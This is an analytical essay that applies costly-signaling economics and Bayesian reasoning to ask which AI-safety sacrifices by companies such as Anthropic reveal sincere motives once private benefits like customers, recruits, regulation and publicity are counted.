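# Which AI safety sacrifices show a company's motives once the private benefits are counted

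## When is a costly act evidence of motive?

A costly signal is an act that conveys hidden information because some kinds of sender would lose too much by copying it. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how able job applicants could convince employers of their ability, and scholars of international relations use it to ask how one government can judge another's intentions. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) raise a similar problem. Several say they put safety first, and as evidence they point to releases they delayed, contracts they refused, and money they pledged to give up. Outsiders can see these sacrifices but have to infer the reasons for them.

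Most of the record concerns two companies in San Francisco, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees with safety as its stated purpose. Their main American competitors are Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Two episodes involving Anthropic illustrate the difficulty of inferring motive from a costly act. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on April 7, 2026, the company published a 244-page system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity capabilities too dangerous for general use and gave access only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare. During a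 separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that other firms stop doing business with the company, and several defense contractors began moving to rival AI providers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

Both episodes cost the company business but may also have brought it some. News that a model is too powerful to sell is good advertising for the firm that built it, and a public quarrel with the military can attract customers and recruits who share the firm's scruples. Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's whole reputation for safety serves as advertising. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, describes a "veneer of safety" that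 the company used to market itself.

Suppose that companies come in only two kinds. A *sincere actor* would accept some loss to make AI safer, even if nobody rewarded it. An *insincere actor* takes a safety measure only when it expects to gain from it. A *private benefit* is anything the actor itself gains from a sacrifice, such as customers, recruits, prestige, favorable rules or legal protection. Real companies contain people of both kinds, and sincerity comes in degrees, but this simple version is enough to show where evidence of motive has to come from.

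Asking a company about its motives is of little use, since a sincere company and an insincere one would give the same answer. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that explicit ethical commitments cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. They do so only if the companies that make them also reliably behave better than the companies that do not. Costly acts look more promising, but cost alone is not enough to show motive.

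### Spence's job market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, the market can fill with bad cars. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car, and owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains that an employer who cannot tell able applicants from weak ones has the same problem, and that Michael Spence found a possible solution. Able applicants can pay for something visible that weak applicants would find too expensive.

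*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) makes the point with a numerical example. Weak workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and able workers produce 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Workers can buy education, which does not affect their output in this example. Counting time and effort as well as money, *y* units of education cost a weak worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2.

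Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a threshold amount of education, T, is able and that everyone else is weak, and so pays 2 to applicants at or above T and 1 to the rest. Only reaching T raises the wage, so every worker chooses either no education or exactly T. The education costs a weak worker T, leaving 2 − T, so a weak worker does better with the wage of 1 if T is more than 1. It costs an able worker only T/2, leaving 2 − T/2, so an able worker does better by getting the education if T is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At T = 1.5, for instance, a weak worker who got the education would be left with 0.5, which is less than the low wage of 1, while an able worker would be left with 1.25.

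Economists call this a *separating* outcome, because the two types behave differently and the employer can infer the hidden fact from the visible act. In a *pooling* outcome, both types do the same thing and the employer learns nothing. Spence found two ways for pooling to happen in the same market. If half the workers are weak and half are able, the average worker produces 1.5. When the employer pays that average to people without education and the threshold is above 1, even able workers are better off not buying education, and nobody studies. When the employer instead assumes that anyone without education is weak and the threshold is below 0.5, everybody studies to avoid looking weak, and the employer still cannot tell them apart. Similarly, a safety measure that every AI company adopts because its absence would look bad could be costly and still provide no evidence about any one of them.

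The example also shows that the size of a sacrifice doesn't measure what it proves. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 greatly raises able workers' education costs but improves the sorting, in Spence's words, "not one bit". If education cost both groups the same amount, no threshold would separate them, because any level worth buying for one group would be worth buying for the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes more generally that signaling can succeed only if its cost differs sufficiently among the senders.

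An act that costs some people less than others can still fail to distinguish them. In one of Spence's examples, workers can get only one or three units of education. Three units cost the able worker more than the higher wage is worth, and one unit costs so little that the weak worker would get it too, so education can't signal ability. Spence also notes that education may bring other returns, such as enjoyment or status, which count as benefits alongside the wage. If the total returns are too high relative to the cost, everyone invests heavily in education and it may stop working as a signal. This last case matters a great deal for AI companies because safety measures often bring them other returns.

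The comparison with a job market has limits. Spence's employer eventually finds out how productive each worker is, so a mistaken belief about degrees is soon corrected. People who watch AI companies seldom get such a correction, because a company's motive may never come to light, and they can be wrong about it for years. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. The leading AI companies are few, famous and constantly watched by the same regulators, journalists and recruits, so a good reputation is one of the benefits of looking sincere.

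### A rule for safety sacrifices

We can apply this logic to safety measures using three quantities. Let C be the gross cost of a measure, meaning everything the company gives up by taking it. Let B be the private benefit the company expects when it acts, and assume for now that sincere and insincere companies could both collect it. Let S be the value a sincere company places on the gain in safety, meaning the most it would give up for that gain without any reward. An insincere company values the gain at zero.

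The insincere actor takes the measure only if B is greater than C, while the sincere actor takes it if B + S is at least C. An act therefore separates the two when its net cost, C − B, is above zero, so that the insincere actor declines, and no more than S, so that the sincere actor still goes ahead.

Suppose C is 100 and S is 80. Everything then depends on B:

| Private benefit (B) | Net cost (C − B) | Sincere actor's overall gain | Insincere actor's overall gain | Who acts |
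|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | +10 | −70 | Only the sincere actor |
| 110 | −10 | +90 | +10 | Both |
| 10 | 90 | −10 | −90 | Neither |

In each row, outsiders see a company give up 100. The act separates sincere companies from insincere ones only when the private benefit is at least 20 and less than 100. At a benefit of 30, for example, only the sincere company acts. At 110, both types act, so the act is not evidence of motive, although the sincere company may have acted for the best of reasons and would have gone ahead for a much smaller reward. At 10, even the sincere company declines, so declining is no evidence of bad faith. By the same arithmetic, a sacrifice of 5 that brings no benefit is better evidence of sincerity than a sacrifice of 1,000 that brings 1,100.

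In Spence's model, the same education costs the two types different amounts. Here, both types bear the same cost and receive the same benefit, and the difference comes from S. The models are still similar, because S can be treated as a reduction in cost. Spence observes that if a worker enjoys education for its own sake, the enjoyment reduces its cost. Likewise, a safety measure has an effective cost of C − S for a company that cares about safety and C for an insincere one.

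Research on how a government can convince another that its aims are peaceful has arrived at much the same conditions. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that a signal is credible only if it would leave a dishonest sender worse off, though an honest sender may still benefit. An act that benefits both types on balance loses its credibility, and neither type is likely to choose an act that leaves both worse off. Yoder also warns that a rising state that is still weak has strong reasons to cooperate whatever its aims, since open hostility would provoke opposition and jeopardize its later gains. Yoder is writing about countries such as China, but a young company that depends on investors, scarce researchers and tolerant regulators is under similar pressure to behave well early on.

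B can depend on what observers conclude. Suppose a sacrifice of 100 brings 30 in ordinary publicity and a further reward of up to 75 if customers and regulators accept it as proof of sincerity. If everyone accepts it, B rises to 105 and insincere companies copy the act, so it no longer proves sincerity. If nobody accepts it, B falls to 30 and only sincere companies act, so observers were wrong to doubt them. If the reward grows in proportion to observers' confidence, the equilibrium is at about 93 percent confidence, where insincere companies break even and only a few of them copy the act. A larger maximum reward lowers that level of confidence. If observers start at even odds and the maximum reward is 140 or more, every insincere company copies the act and observers remain at 50 percent.

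C is also hard to estimate, because it is the cost as the company sees it, and outsiders may see it differently. In 2023, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI, with private companies' release of large language models as one of its case studies. It cautioned that commercial actors may think about the costs differently from governments or from firms in other industries.

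### From a rule to odds

Nobody outside a company knows C, B and S exactly, and companies themselves miscalculate. Boards also split, and a sincere company sometimes loses its nerve. An observer therefore needs probabilities instead of the rule's yes-or-no verdicts, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise them in light of evidence. It requires estimates of how likely a sincere company and an insincere one would each be to perform the act. The first estimate divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, and an act is *diagnostic* if the ratio is above 1. The observer multiplies the old odds that the company is sincere by this ratio to get the new odds.

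Suppose a sincere company would make a certain sacrifice with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an observer who began at even odds should become 80 percent confident that the company is sincere. Then a journalist discovers that the sacrifice also gave the company a valuable commercial advantage, and that its executives expected this. Both types of company now look more likely to have made the sacrifice, perhaps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The ratio falls to about 1.3, and the observer's confidence should fall to about 56 percent.

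In the second case, a sincere company is more likely to make the sacrifice (0.9, up from 0.8), but the sacrifice provides almost no evidence of sincerity. Defenders of a company often argue that its conduct is what one would expect from people who care about safety. This can be true and still be weak evidence of motive, because it leaves out how likely an insincere company would be to act the same way.

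The conclusion also depends on how likely the company seemed to be sincere before the act. A skeptic who starts at 20 percent would rise to 50 percent on the first set of numbers and to about 24 percent on the second. Two reasonable people can therefore agree about what an act cost and what it brought in, and still end up far apart. They should still agree on how far, and in which direction, the act ought to move them.

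Once a safety measure becomes profitable, taking it is only weak evidence of sincerity, but declining it is still a fairly bad sign. On the first set of numbers, the probability that a company is sincere falls from 50 percent to 20 percent if it does not make the sacrifice. On the second set, where the measure is profitable, the probability falls almost as far, to 25 percent, because few sincere companies would pass up such a measure.

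Two unrelated sacrifices, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would together move an observer from even odds that a company is sincere to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. The ratios can be multiplied only if the acts are independent within each type of company, sincere and insincere. An insincere company that had decided to compete on its reputation for safety would make many visible sacrifices as part of one plan, so the tenth would add almost no evidence to the first.

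These numbers are illustrations, and no one has measured the true ones for any AI company. The method is useful mainly because it makes disagreements specific. If one person puts the insincere company's probability at 0.2 and another puts it at 0.7, they disagree about what that company stood to gain, which can be checked at least partly against the record. The method also explains why a larger net loss, though not a larger gross cost by itself, can be stronger evidence. In Spence's example, an education requirement that already sorts workers perfectly would not sort them any better if it were raised. But an observer who is unsure about B will be more confident that an insincere company would have refused if the apparent net loss is large, which is why Yoder can say that credibility grows with the net cost to a dishonest sender.

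### Signals and indices

Three years before Spence's article, the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. He wanted to know how governments form beliefs about one another when each has reason to deceive. He separated *signals*, which an actor sends to influence what others believe, from *indices*, which observers believe are tied to the actor's real character. In his 2000 profile *Robert Jervis*, Snyder describes signals as statements of intention made "on the cheap", and indices as evidence too costly, or too integral to the actor's basic make-up, to fake. He equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals.

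Spence borrowed the terms "signal" and "index" from Jervis and changed their meanings, which can cause confusion. For Spence, a signal is anything about themselves that applicants can alter, such as education, and an index is anything they cannot, such as age. For Jervis, an index can be a piece of behavior, which is the useful sense for companies. A press release about responsible development is a signal. The way a company divides its computing power between safety research and products may be an index, as may its response to an awkward internal test result a week before a launch.

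An index loses its value once the actor learns that others are watching it and finds a way to produce it for show. If investors and journalists began to rank AI companies by the share of staff who work on safety, a company could reclassify staff as safety workers without changing their work. According to Snyder, Jervis was already writing about the manipulation of indices in 1970. Rosenstock raises the same worry about AI developers under the name "gamification", in which knowing a signal's role in a scheme of rewards can weaken its link to what it stood for.

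A costly act can be evidence of motive even if the company did not intend it as a signal. Spence's job applicants need not think of themselves as signaling, and Rosenstock points out that companies cannot choose which of their visible actions others treat as ethically revealing. An expensive safety measure is better evidence of motive if the company took it without thinking about how it would look than if it planned the announcement first.

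### Four tests

The rule and the likelihood ratio can help identify sacrifices that an insincere company would have been unlikely to make. Four features of an act should each raise the ratio by changing a different part of the calculation.

- **Costs borne unobserved.** A company that does not expect anyone to learn of its sacrifice cannot expect customers, recruits or praise in return, so B is small and an insincere actor has little reason to bother.
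- **Costs falling on the decision-makers.** Executives can be generous with money that belongs to shareholders or donors, so a loss to the people who made the choice is better evidence about *their* motives than an equal loss to the company.
- **Costs paid before the benefits could be foreseen.** Only the benefit that an actor expected can have motivated it, so a windfall that nobody saw coming does not explain the sacrifice away.
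- **Costs that would deter an insincere actor more.** A *differential cost*, one that weighs more heavily on an insincere actor than on a sincere one, restores the condition on which Spence's model depends, as when a company agrees to a penalty that it will pay only if it breaks its word.

Penalties for a broken promise are one of several ways to create such a difference. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costs by when the sender pays them and whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. An act can pass one of the four tests and fail another. For example, a company may make a sacrifice in secret but entirely with investors' money, while founders who give away their own fortunes usually do so in public.

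## How do private benefits change what a sacrifice shows?

Under the simple rule for safety sacrifices, an insincere company makes one only if the private benefit B exceeds the cost C. The rule treats safety as a yes-or-no choice and assumes that every company values the benefit equally. In practice, companies also choose how much safety to pay for, and some want money or praise more than others do. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) analyzes this more general case to explain why paying people for good deeds, such as giving blood, sometimes leads to fewer good deeds. Part of the explanation is that a reward makes observers less sure why anyone acted.

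### Why a reward obscures the motive

In simplified notation, each person in Bénabou and Tirole's model chooses a level of contribution, *a*, that makes this sum as large as possible:

(v + m·y)·a − C(a) + p·E(v | a, y) − q·E(m | a, y)

- *v* is the value the person places on doing good for its own sake.
- *y* is the reward for each unit of contribution, and *m* is how much the person cares about money.
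- *C(a)* is the cost of contributing.
- *E(v | a, y)* is observers' estimate of *v* once they have seen the contribution and know the reward. *E(m | a, y)* is their estimate of *m*.
- *p* and *q* measure how much the person wants to look public-spirited and to avoid looking greedy. Both grow as more people watch.

For an AI company, *v* corresponds to S, the value it places on the gain in safety. B is the reward plus any gain in reputation.

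People keep contributing until the cost of contributing a little more equals the sum of three motives: their concern for the cause, the reward, and the gain in reputation. Observers see only the total. If there is no reward and everyone cares equally about reputation, observers can work out exactly how much each person cares about the cause. When there is a reward, a large contribution may come from someone who cares a lot about the cause or from someone who cares a lot about money.

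Bénabou and Tirole calculate how much observers can still learn when *v* and *m* follow normal distributions. If a contribution reveals that someone's combined motivation, *v + my*, is 10 units above average, observers should raise their estimate of *v* by 10ρ. When *v* and *m* are unrelated, ρ = 1/(1 + θ²y²), where θ is the spread of *m* across people divided by the spread of *v*. The table applies their formulas to a case where the two spreads are equal.

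| Reward (y) | Change in estimated *v* if *v* and *m* are unrelated | Change in estimated *v* if their correlation is −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | +8 | +13.3 |
| 1 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 | +2 | −3.3 |

When how much people care about the cause is unrelated to how much they care about money, a larger reward steadily weakens the evidence of altruism but never completely removes it. In the last column, people who care more about the cause tend to care less about money. A small reward then makes a large contribution slightly *better* evidence of altruism, because the reward appeals least to the people who care most about the cause. A large reward attracts mainly people who want the money, so a large contribution becomes evidence against altruism.

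Private rewards make motives harder to infer because people differ in how much they want the rewards. If everyone valued money equally, observers could subtract the reward and attribute the rest of the sacrifice to altruism. It therefore helps to ask how far an AI company went beyond the amount of safety that its private benefits alone would justify. A company that delays a product for a month when two weeks would have earned the same praise reveals more about its motives than one that stops at two weeks.

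Publicity has a similar effect. Some people care more about their image than others, and observers can't see how much any one person cares. The more visible a good deed is, the more observers suspect it was done for show. Publicity can therefore make a company's sacrifice weaker evidence of its motives, even when the company makes no money from it.

Rewards can also reduce the number of good deeds. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would join a blood donor program. Without payment, 52 percent of women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30 percent did, but 53 percent agreed when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity. Men's responses (28, 37 and 33 percent) did not change significantly. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women had more reason to want to appear caring, to others or to themselves,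 and that giving the fee away restored the deed's original meaning. They caution that letting people refuse a reward does not always work so well. The question of whether giving away a reward restores a deed's meaning also arises when the founders of an AI company pledge to give away what they earn.

### How safety can pay an AI company

An observer needs some idea of B to apply this to a real company. The most useful single document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 when it applied to sell shares to the public. American securities law makes companies liable for material misstatements and omissions in a prospectus, so a statement there deserves more weight than the same statement in a blog post.

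Business customers probably offer the largest potential benefit. A company that builds its operations on an AI model has reason to prefer a supplier whose models seem unlikely to leak its data or embarrass it. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by mid-2026, and more than 80 percent of it came from business clients. If a reputation for safety accounted for 5 percent of those clients' spending, it would bring in nearly $2 billion a year.

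Nobody has published a reliable figure for that share. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers, which a company could have chosen without any interest in safety. Better evidence would include buyers' recorded reasons for choosing a supplier, any premium they paid, and whether they left after Anthropic weakened a safety commitment. In its prospectus, quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026), Anthropic warns that any safety-related controversy or incident "could prove significantly damaging to our business", regardless of fault. Even an insincere company would pay to prevent accidents that its customers would notice and blame on it.

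A safety reputation may also help a company attract and keep staff. Research on other industries makes this plausible. *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) cites studies in which socially responsible companies had more motivated employees. An AI company would benefit by paying less. If 500 researchers each accepted $200,000 a year less than a rival had offered, for example, their employer would save $100 million a year. Measuring this saving would require collecting the competing offers and the reasons people gave for accepting or leaving, and separating those who came for safety from those who expected the company's shares to rise.

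Support for regulation can be profitable too. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with different motives can back the same rule, and called them "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. Economists who study how companies raise their rivals' costs have shown that a company can gain even from a rule that raises its own. Suppose a testing requirement adds $2 per unit to one company's costs and $5 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $4. The first company then earns $2 more on each unit it sells.

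An AI company that already tests its models heavily could be in that position, since a law requiring tests would add little to its costs. To estimate the benefit, one would compare what a proposed rule would cost each developer and check whether the company also supports rules it doesn't yet meet. Lansing suspects Anthropic of wanting to keep regulation in its own hands, noting that the company objected in 2024 to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. A company that wants rules it can easily meet might act this way, but so might one that sincerely thought the first bill was badly designed.

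The prospectus passages that Lansing reproduces mostly describe burdens on Anthropic itself. The company says it has advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors", which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. It also says regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements for it "compared to less transparent competitors". It supports industry-wide standards to keep AI capabilities from advancing faster than the safety practices they require, which it acknowledges could "affect how and when we develop or release new models".

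A rule for the whole industry puts each company at less of a disadvantage than acting alone, because its rivals have to slow down too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators by itself but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does the same. A company might take that position sincerely, because slowing down alone would let less careful developers get ahead, or insincerely, because it will probably never have to keep a promise that depends on everyone else. Support for a common rule is therefore weaker evidence of motive than delaying while rivals carry on.

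Publicity is the easiest benefit to see, but its value is hard to measure. Lansing argues that speaking loudly about the dangers of AI is good public relations for Anthropic, because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. One test would be whether a company's sign-ups and sales rose more after a safety announcement than those of similar companies did over the same period. Timing can also be a clue. Lin-Healy and Small (2013), in *Nice Guys Finish Last*, recall that Mark Zuckerberg gave $100 million to the public schools of Newark, New Jersey, one week before the premiere of *The Social Network*, a film that portrayed him unfavorably. Many people took the gift for a public relations move. The timing is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show what Zuckerberg would have given without the film.

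Finally, careful testing can reduce the risk of lawsuits and help a company defend itself when something goes wrong. Insurance premiums, past settlements and the advice of company lawyers would help to show how much this is worth. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so beyond a certain point a larger disaster does not increase its legal bill. Insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Even an insincere company has a reason to avoid bankruptcy, but that reason does not grow with the number of other people harmed. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a good explanation for filters that block defamatory answers, but a poorer one for expensive work on dangers that would bankrupt the company many times over.

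### What the prospectus can establish

An observer should also weigh these benefits against the political backlash Anthropic describes. The company writes that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company foresees possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It still expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy. Nolan reports a warning that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, however the courts rule.

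These warnings need careful reading because companies write risk factors defensively. Investors can sue over a danger that a company failed to mention, while an unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm. Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A risk's inclusion in a list that long is weak evidence of how large or likely it is. The passages on regulation and political backlash also give no dollar amounts, so a reader cannot subtract the costs from the benefits.

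Some sentences in the prospectus are still more informative than others. Anthropic says that regulators *have* used its disclosures against it, whereas a standard precaution would say only that they could. This is a factual statement, and the company could face legal claims if it is false. That protection against false statements was incomplete in October 2026, because the registration had not yet taken effect (Anthropic, 2026) and the company says on the cover of the prospectus that its contents may change.

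A prospectus is also a sales document, and most investors would rather not hear that a company plans to give up profits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic's public statements about its mission are biased toward overstating that willingness, since their readers include recruits and regulators who may reward devotion to safety. A claim that the company makes to both audiences, such as its intention to continue its advocacy despite the political consequences, is more credible than one it makes only to the audience that would like to hear it.

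According to the cover page, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Investors who buy its shares therefore have notice that the company may forgo some profit. This makes sacrifices easier to defend, but it doesn't establish that the company will make them.

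### How people judge good deeds that pay

People who learn that a good deed benefited the doer may discount it too heavily. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, found that people sometimes judge such a deed more harshly than a selfish act that helps no one else.

In the first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Those who read that she worked at a homeless shelter rated his morality 4.75 on average on a nine-point scale. Those who read that she worked at a coffee shop rated it 5.62, although his motive was the same and the shelter work helped people in need. A third group read both versions and rated his morality about equally in both, while recognizing that the shelter work did more good. The harsher judgment seems to depend on seeing the charitable case by itself.

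People were also willing to act on such judgments. In the second experiment, 93 participants chose between a fundraiser who took a percentage and one who charged a small flat fee. Participants who imagined running a charity were willing to forgo an average of about $173,000 in potential funds before hiring the fundraiser who profited more, compared with $59,000 for those who imagined raising money for a corporation.

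Newman and Cain suspected that people compare the profitable good deed with a selfless version of it, but do not compare the selfish act with anything better. They tested this on 145 participants with a story about a business owner who wanted more customers and spent millions on either charity or advertising. The charitable owner scored 5.70 and the advertiser 6.34, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers reminded participants that the owner could have chosen the other option, the charitable owner scored higher, at 6.53 against 5.49 for the advertiser. Alcala and colleagues (2022), in *Tainted altruism*, repeated the second and third experiments with 501 Americans and confirmed the results.

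The fourth experiment is closest to the case of an AI company. It was about a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. The experiment divided 206 participants into four groups and gave each group different information.

| What participants read | Morality | Liking and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about Gap only | 5.86 | 5.74 |
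| Gap gives half the profits to charity | 7.12 | 5.91 |
| The same, and Gap keeps the other half | 5.93 | 5.16 |
| The same, and Gap did not have to give anything | 6.91 | 5.83 |

Mentioning Gap's profit removed almost all the moral credit it had earned by giving. People who were told about the profit liked and trusted Gap less than people who knew nothing about the campaign, but they did not rate it as less moral. Adding one sentence pointing out that Gap could have given nothing restored most of the lost credit.

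Hafenbrädl argues that people object more to an undeserved claim for praise than to the benefit itself. In one experiment with 601 participants, a resort owner cleaned up a polluted beach purely to attract tourists. Participants rated his morality 6.53 on average when the company advertised the cleanup and 6.98 when it kept quiet, although it earned the same either way. An owner who only renovated his kitchen and pool scored 7.15. In another experiment, which reused the story of the volunteer, participants no longer penalized the man for working at the shelter when he admitted his real motive at the start. An AI company that openly says its safety work is also good business might therefore lose less trust than one that presents the same work as pure sacrifice.

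These experiments are a limited guide to judging companies because in most of them the researchers told participants that the actor was selfish and then asked how moral he was. People who watch an AI company have to infer its motive themselves. In four studies of that kind of inference, published in 2011, the psychologists Clayton Critcher and David Dunning found that people tend to reinterpret selfless behavior as self-interested but do not search selfish behavior for hidden kindness. In one study, learning that selfless behavior was common led participants to see more self-interest in it. In two others, Critcher and Dunning used Bayes' rule to calculate how much self-interest participants should have seen, given the participants' prior beliefs. Participants saw too much in apparently selfless acts and about the right amount in apparently selfish ones.

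In their last study, according to McCambridge (2012), 200 students read profiles of ten real philanthropists whom the press had praised, then looked again at five of them. They rated all ten from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning very unselfish. The average was about 6, but the five they had looked at twice averaged 5.5. The difference is modest, and further thought can uncover real motives as well as imaginary ones, but the students had received no new facts about the donors they reconsidered. A company that the press discusses for months may face growing cynicism even if nobody learns anything new about what it gained.

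### How large should the discount be?

The earlier example can show how much a private benefit should matter. In it, a measure costs 100 and a sincere company values the safety gain at 80. Suppose the company knows the private benefit, B, but observers can only estimate it, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 30. The observers start at even odds that the company is sincere, then see it take the measure.

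| Observers' best estimate of B | Chance that a sincere company acts | Chance that an insincere company acts | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in sincerity after the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% | 1% | 64 | 98% |
| 60 | 91% | 9% | 10 | 91% |
| 90 | 99% | 37% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 110 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 150 | Almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |

If observers estimate the private benefit at 90, which covers most of the cost, the measure should still raise their confidence in the company's sincerity from 50 to 73 percent. Even at an estimate of 110, when they think the measure probably made money, it remains weak evidence of sincerity because they may have overestimated the benefit. It provides almost no evidence only when the estimated benefit is so far above the cost that almost any company would have acted. A critic who finds one private benefit therefore still has to show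 that the company expected benefits roughly as large as the cost before dismissing the sacrifice as evidence.

In this example, confidence never falls below its starting point, since a sincere company takes every measure that an insincere one would take. Treating a profitable safety measure as a sign of *bad* faith, as some participants in the experiments seemed to do, requires a further reason to think that insincere companies gain more from it. They sometimes do, as when a company publishes voluntary safety commitments to persuade legislators that a binding law is unnecessary. An insincere company would count the law's defeat as a benefit, while a sincere company that thought the law would make AI safer would count it as a loss. Evidence that the company lobbied against the law while advertising its commitments could then justify less confidence in its sincerity.

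## Do costs borne out of sight show more than public ones?

A company that lobbies against a safety law while advertising its own commitments usually does the lobbying in private. Many other decisions that show how much a company will give up for safety are also made in private. The argument for giving these decisions extra weight is that a company can't be making a sacrifice to impress people if it expects no one to see it.

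In the earlier example, a measure costs a company 100, and a sincere company values the gain in safety at 80. Suppose public credit for the measure is worth 110. If the company announces the measure, both kinds of company benefit from adopting it. If it keeps quiet and has only an even chance of discovery, the expected credit falls to 55, and only a sincere company adopts the measure. With no chance of discovery, even a sincere company declines, because the measure costs more than the safety gain is worth to it. Large sacrifices made in complete secrecy should therefore be rare even among sincere companies, so the lack of a known example is little evidence that a company is insincere.

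The argument weakens once observers adopt it. *Virtue Discounting* reports that people rate someone who does a good deed as less virtuous when others can observe it. Telling the raters that the person wanted a better reputation roughly doubles the penalty, though they still rate the person positively. Hidden deeds may therefore earn extra credit when they come to light. If the discovery of a hidden measure brought credit worth 240 instead of 110, an even chance of discovery would be worth 120, which is more than the measure costs, so an insincere company would hide its good deeds too.

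### The audience for a hidden act

Few corporate decisions are secret from everyone. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) make a similar point about charity. Donors in the United States made 17 anonymous gifts of more than $10 million each in 2017, but the recipient and the donor's close friends often know who gave the money. When an AI company delays a product, its employees, directors and investors may all know. If the delay earns their loyalty, the company gains a private benefit even if the public never hears of it.

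Secrecy can also be profitable. A company that says nothing about a capable model gives its rivals less to copy, and silence about a worrying test result avoids questions from regulators. Individuals have their own reasons to be discreet. Hoffman and colleagues mention donors who want to avoid further requests for money, and *No good deed goes unpunished* cites experiments in which people felt uncomfortable when someone drew attention to their moral actions.

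Being watched affects behavior on average. People typically give more to charity when the gift is public, and prefer to give publicly, according to research cited in *Hidden altruism in a real-world setting*. But a meta-analysis cited in *No good deed goes unpunished* found that the overall effect on good behavior was small and varied widely with the circumstances. An observer should therefore ask who was likely to find out about a particular act, and how much their good opinion was worth to the company.

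The public also hears only about the hidden acts that somebody reveals. Suppose a sincere company makes a certain hidden sacrifice with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. For an observer who could see every such act, the likelihood ratio in favor of sincerity would be 5. Now suppose the insincere company always arranges for its sacrifice to come out, since it has no other reason to make one, while the sincere company's comes out a fifth of the time. The public then learns of a sacrifice with probability 0.1 for either company, and the ratio falls to 1. If an investigator uncovered the acts without the companies' help, and was equally likely to find either kind, the ratio would still be 5. How strongly a hidden act indicates sincerity therefore depends on who revealed it and what they stood to gain.

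### The signal-burying game

Hoffman and colleagues built a mathematical model, the signal-burying game, to explain why someone who wants a good reputation might hide a good deed. In the game, a sender wants a receiver to accept them as a partner. Each sender's type is high, medium or low, and only the sender knows it. Weakly selective receivers gain from a partnership with a high or medium sender, while strongly selective receivers gain only from a high one.

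A sender can stay silent, send a clear signal that every receiver sees, or, at the same cost, send a buried signal that a receiver notices only some of the time. Either signal costs low-type senders so much that they never send it. A receiver who notices a buried signal can tell that the sender tried to hide it, but a receiver who misses it can't distinguish the sender from one who stayed silent.

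Under some conditions the game has an equilibrium in which high senders bury their signals and medium senders display theirs, meaning that nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Strongly selective receivers accept only senders whose buried signals they notice, while weakly selective receivers accept anyone whose signal they see. A high sender who buries a signal gains some strongly selective partners and loses some weakly selective ones.

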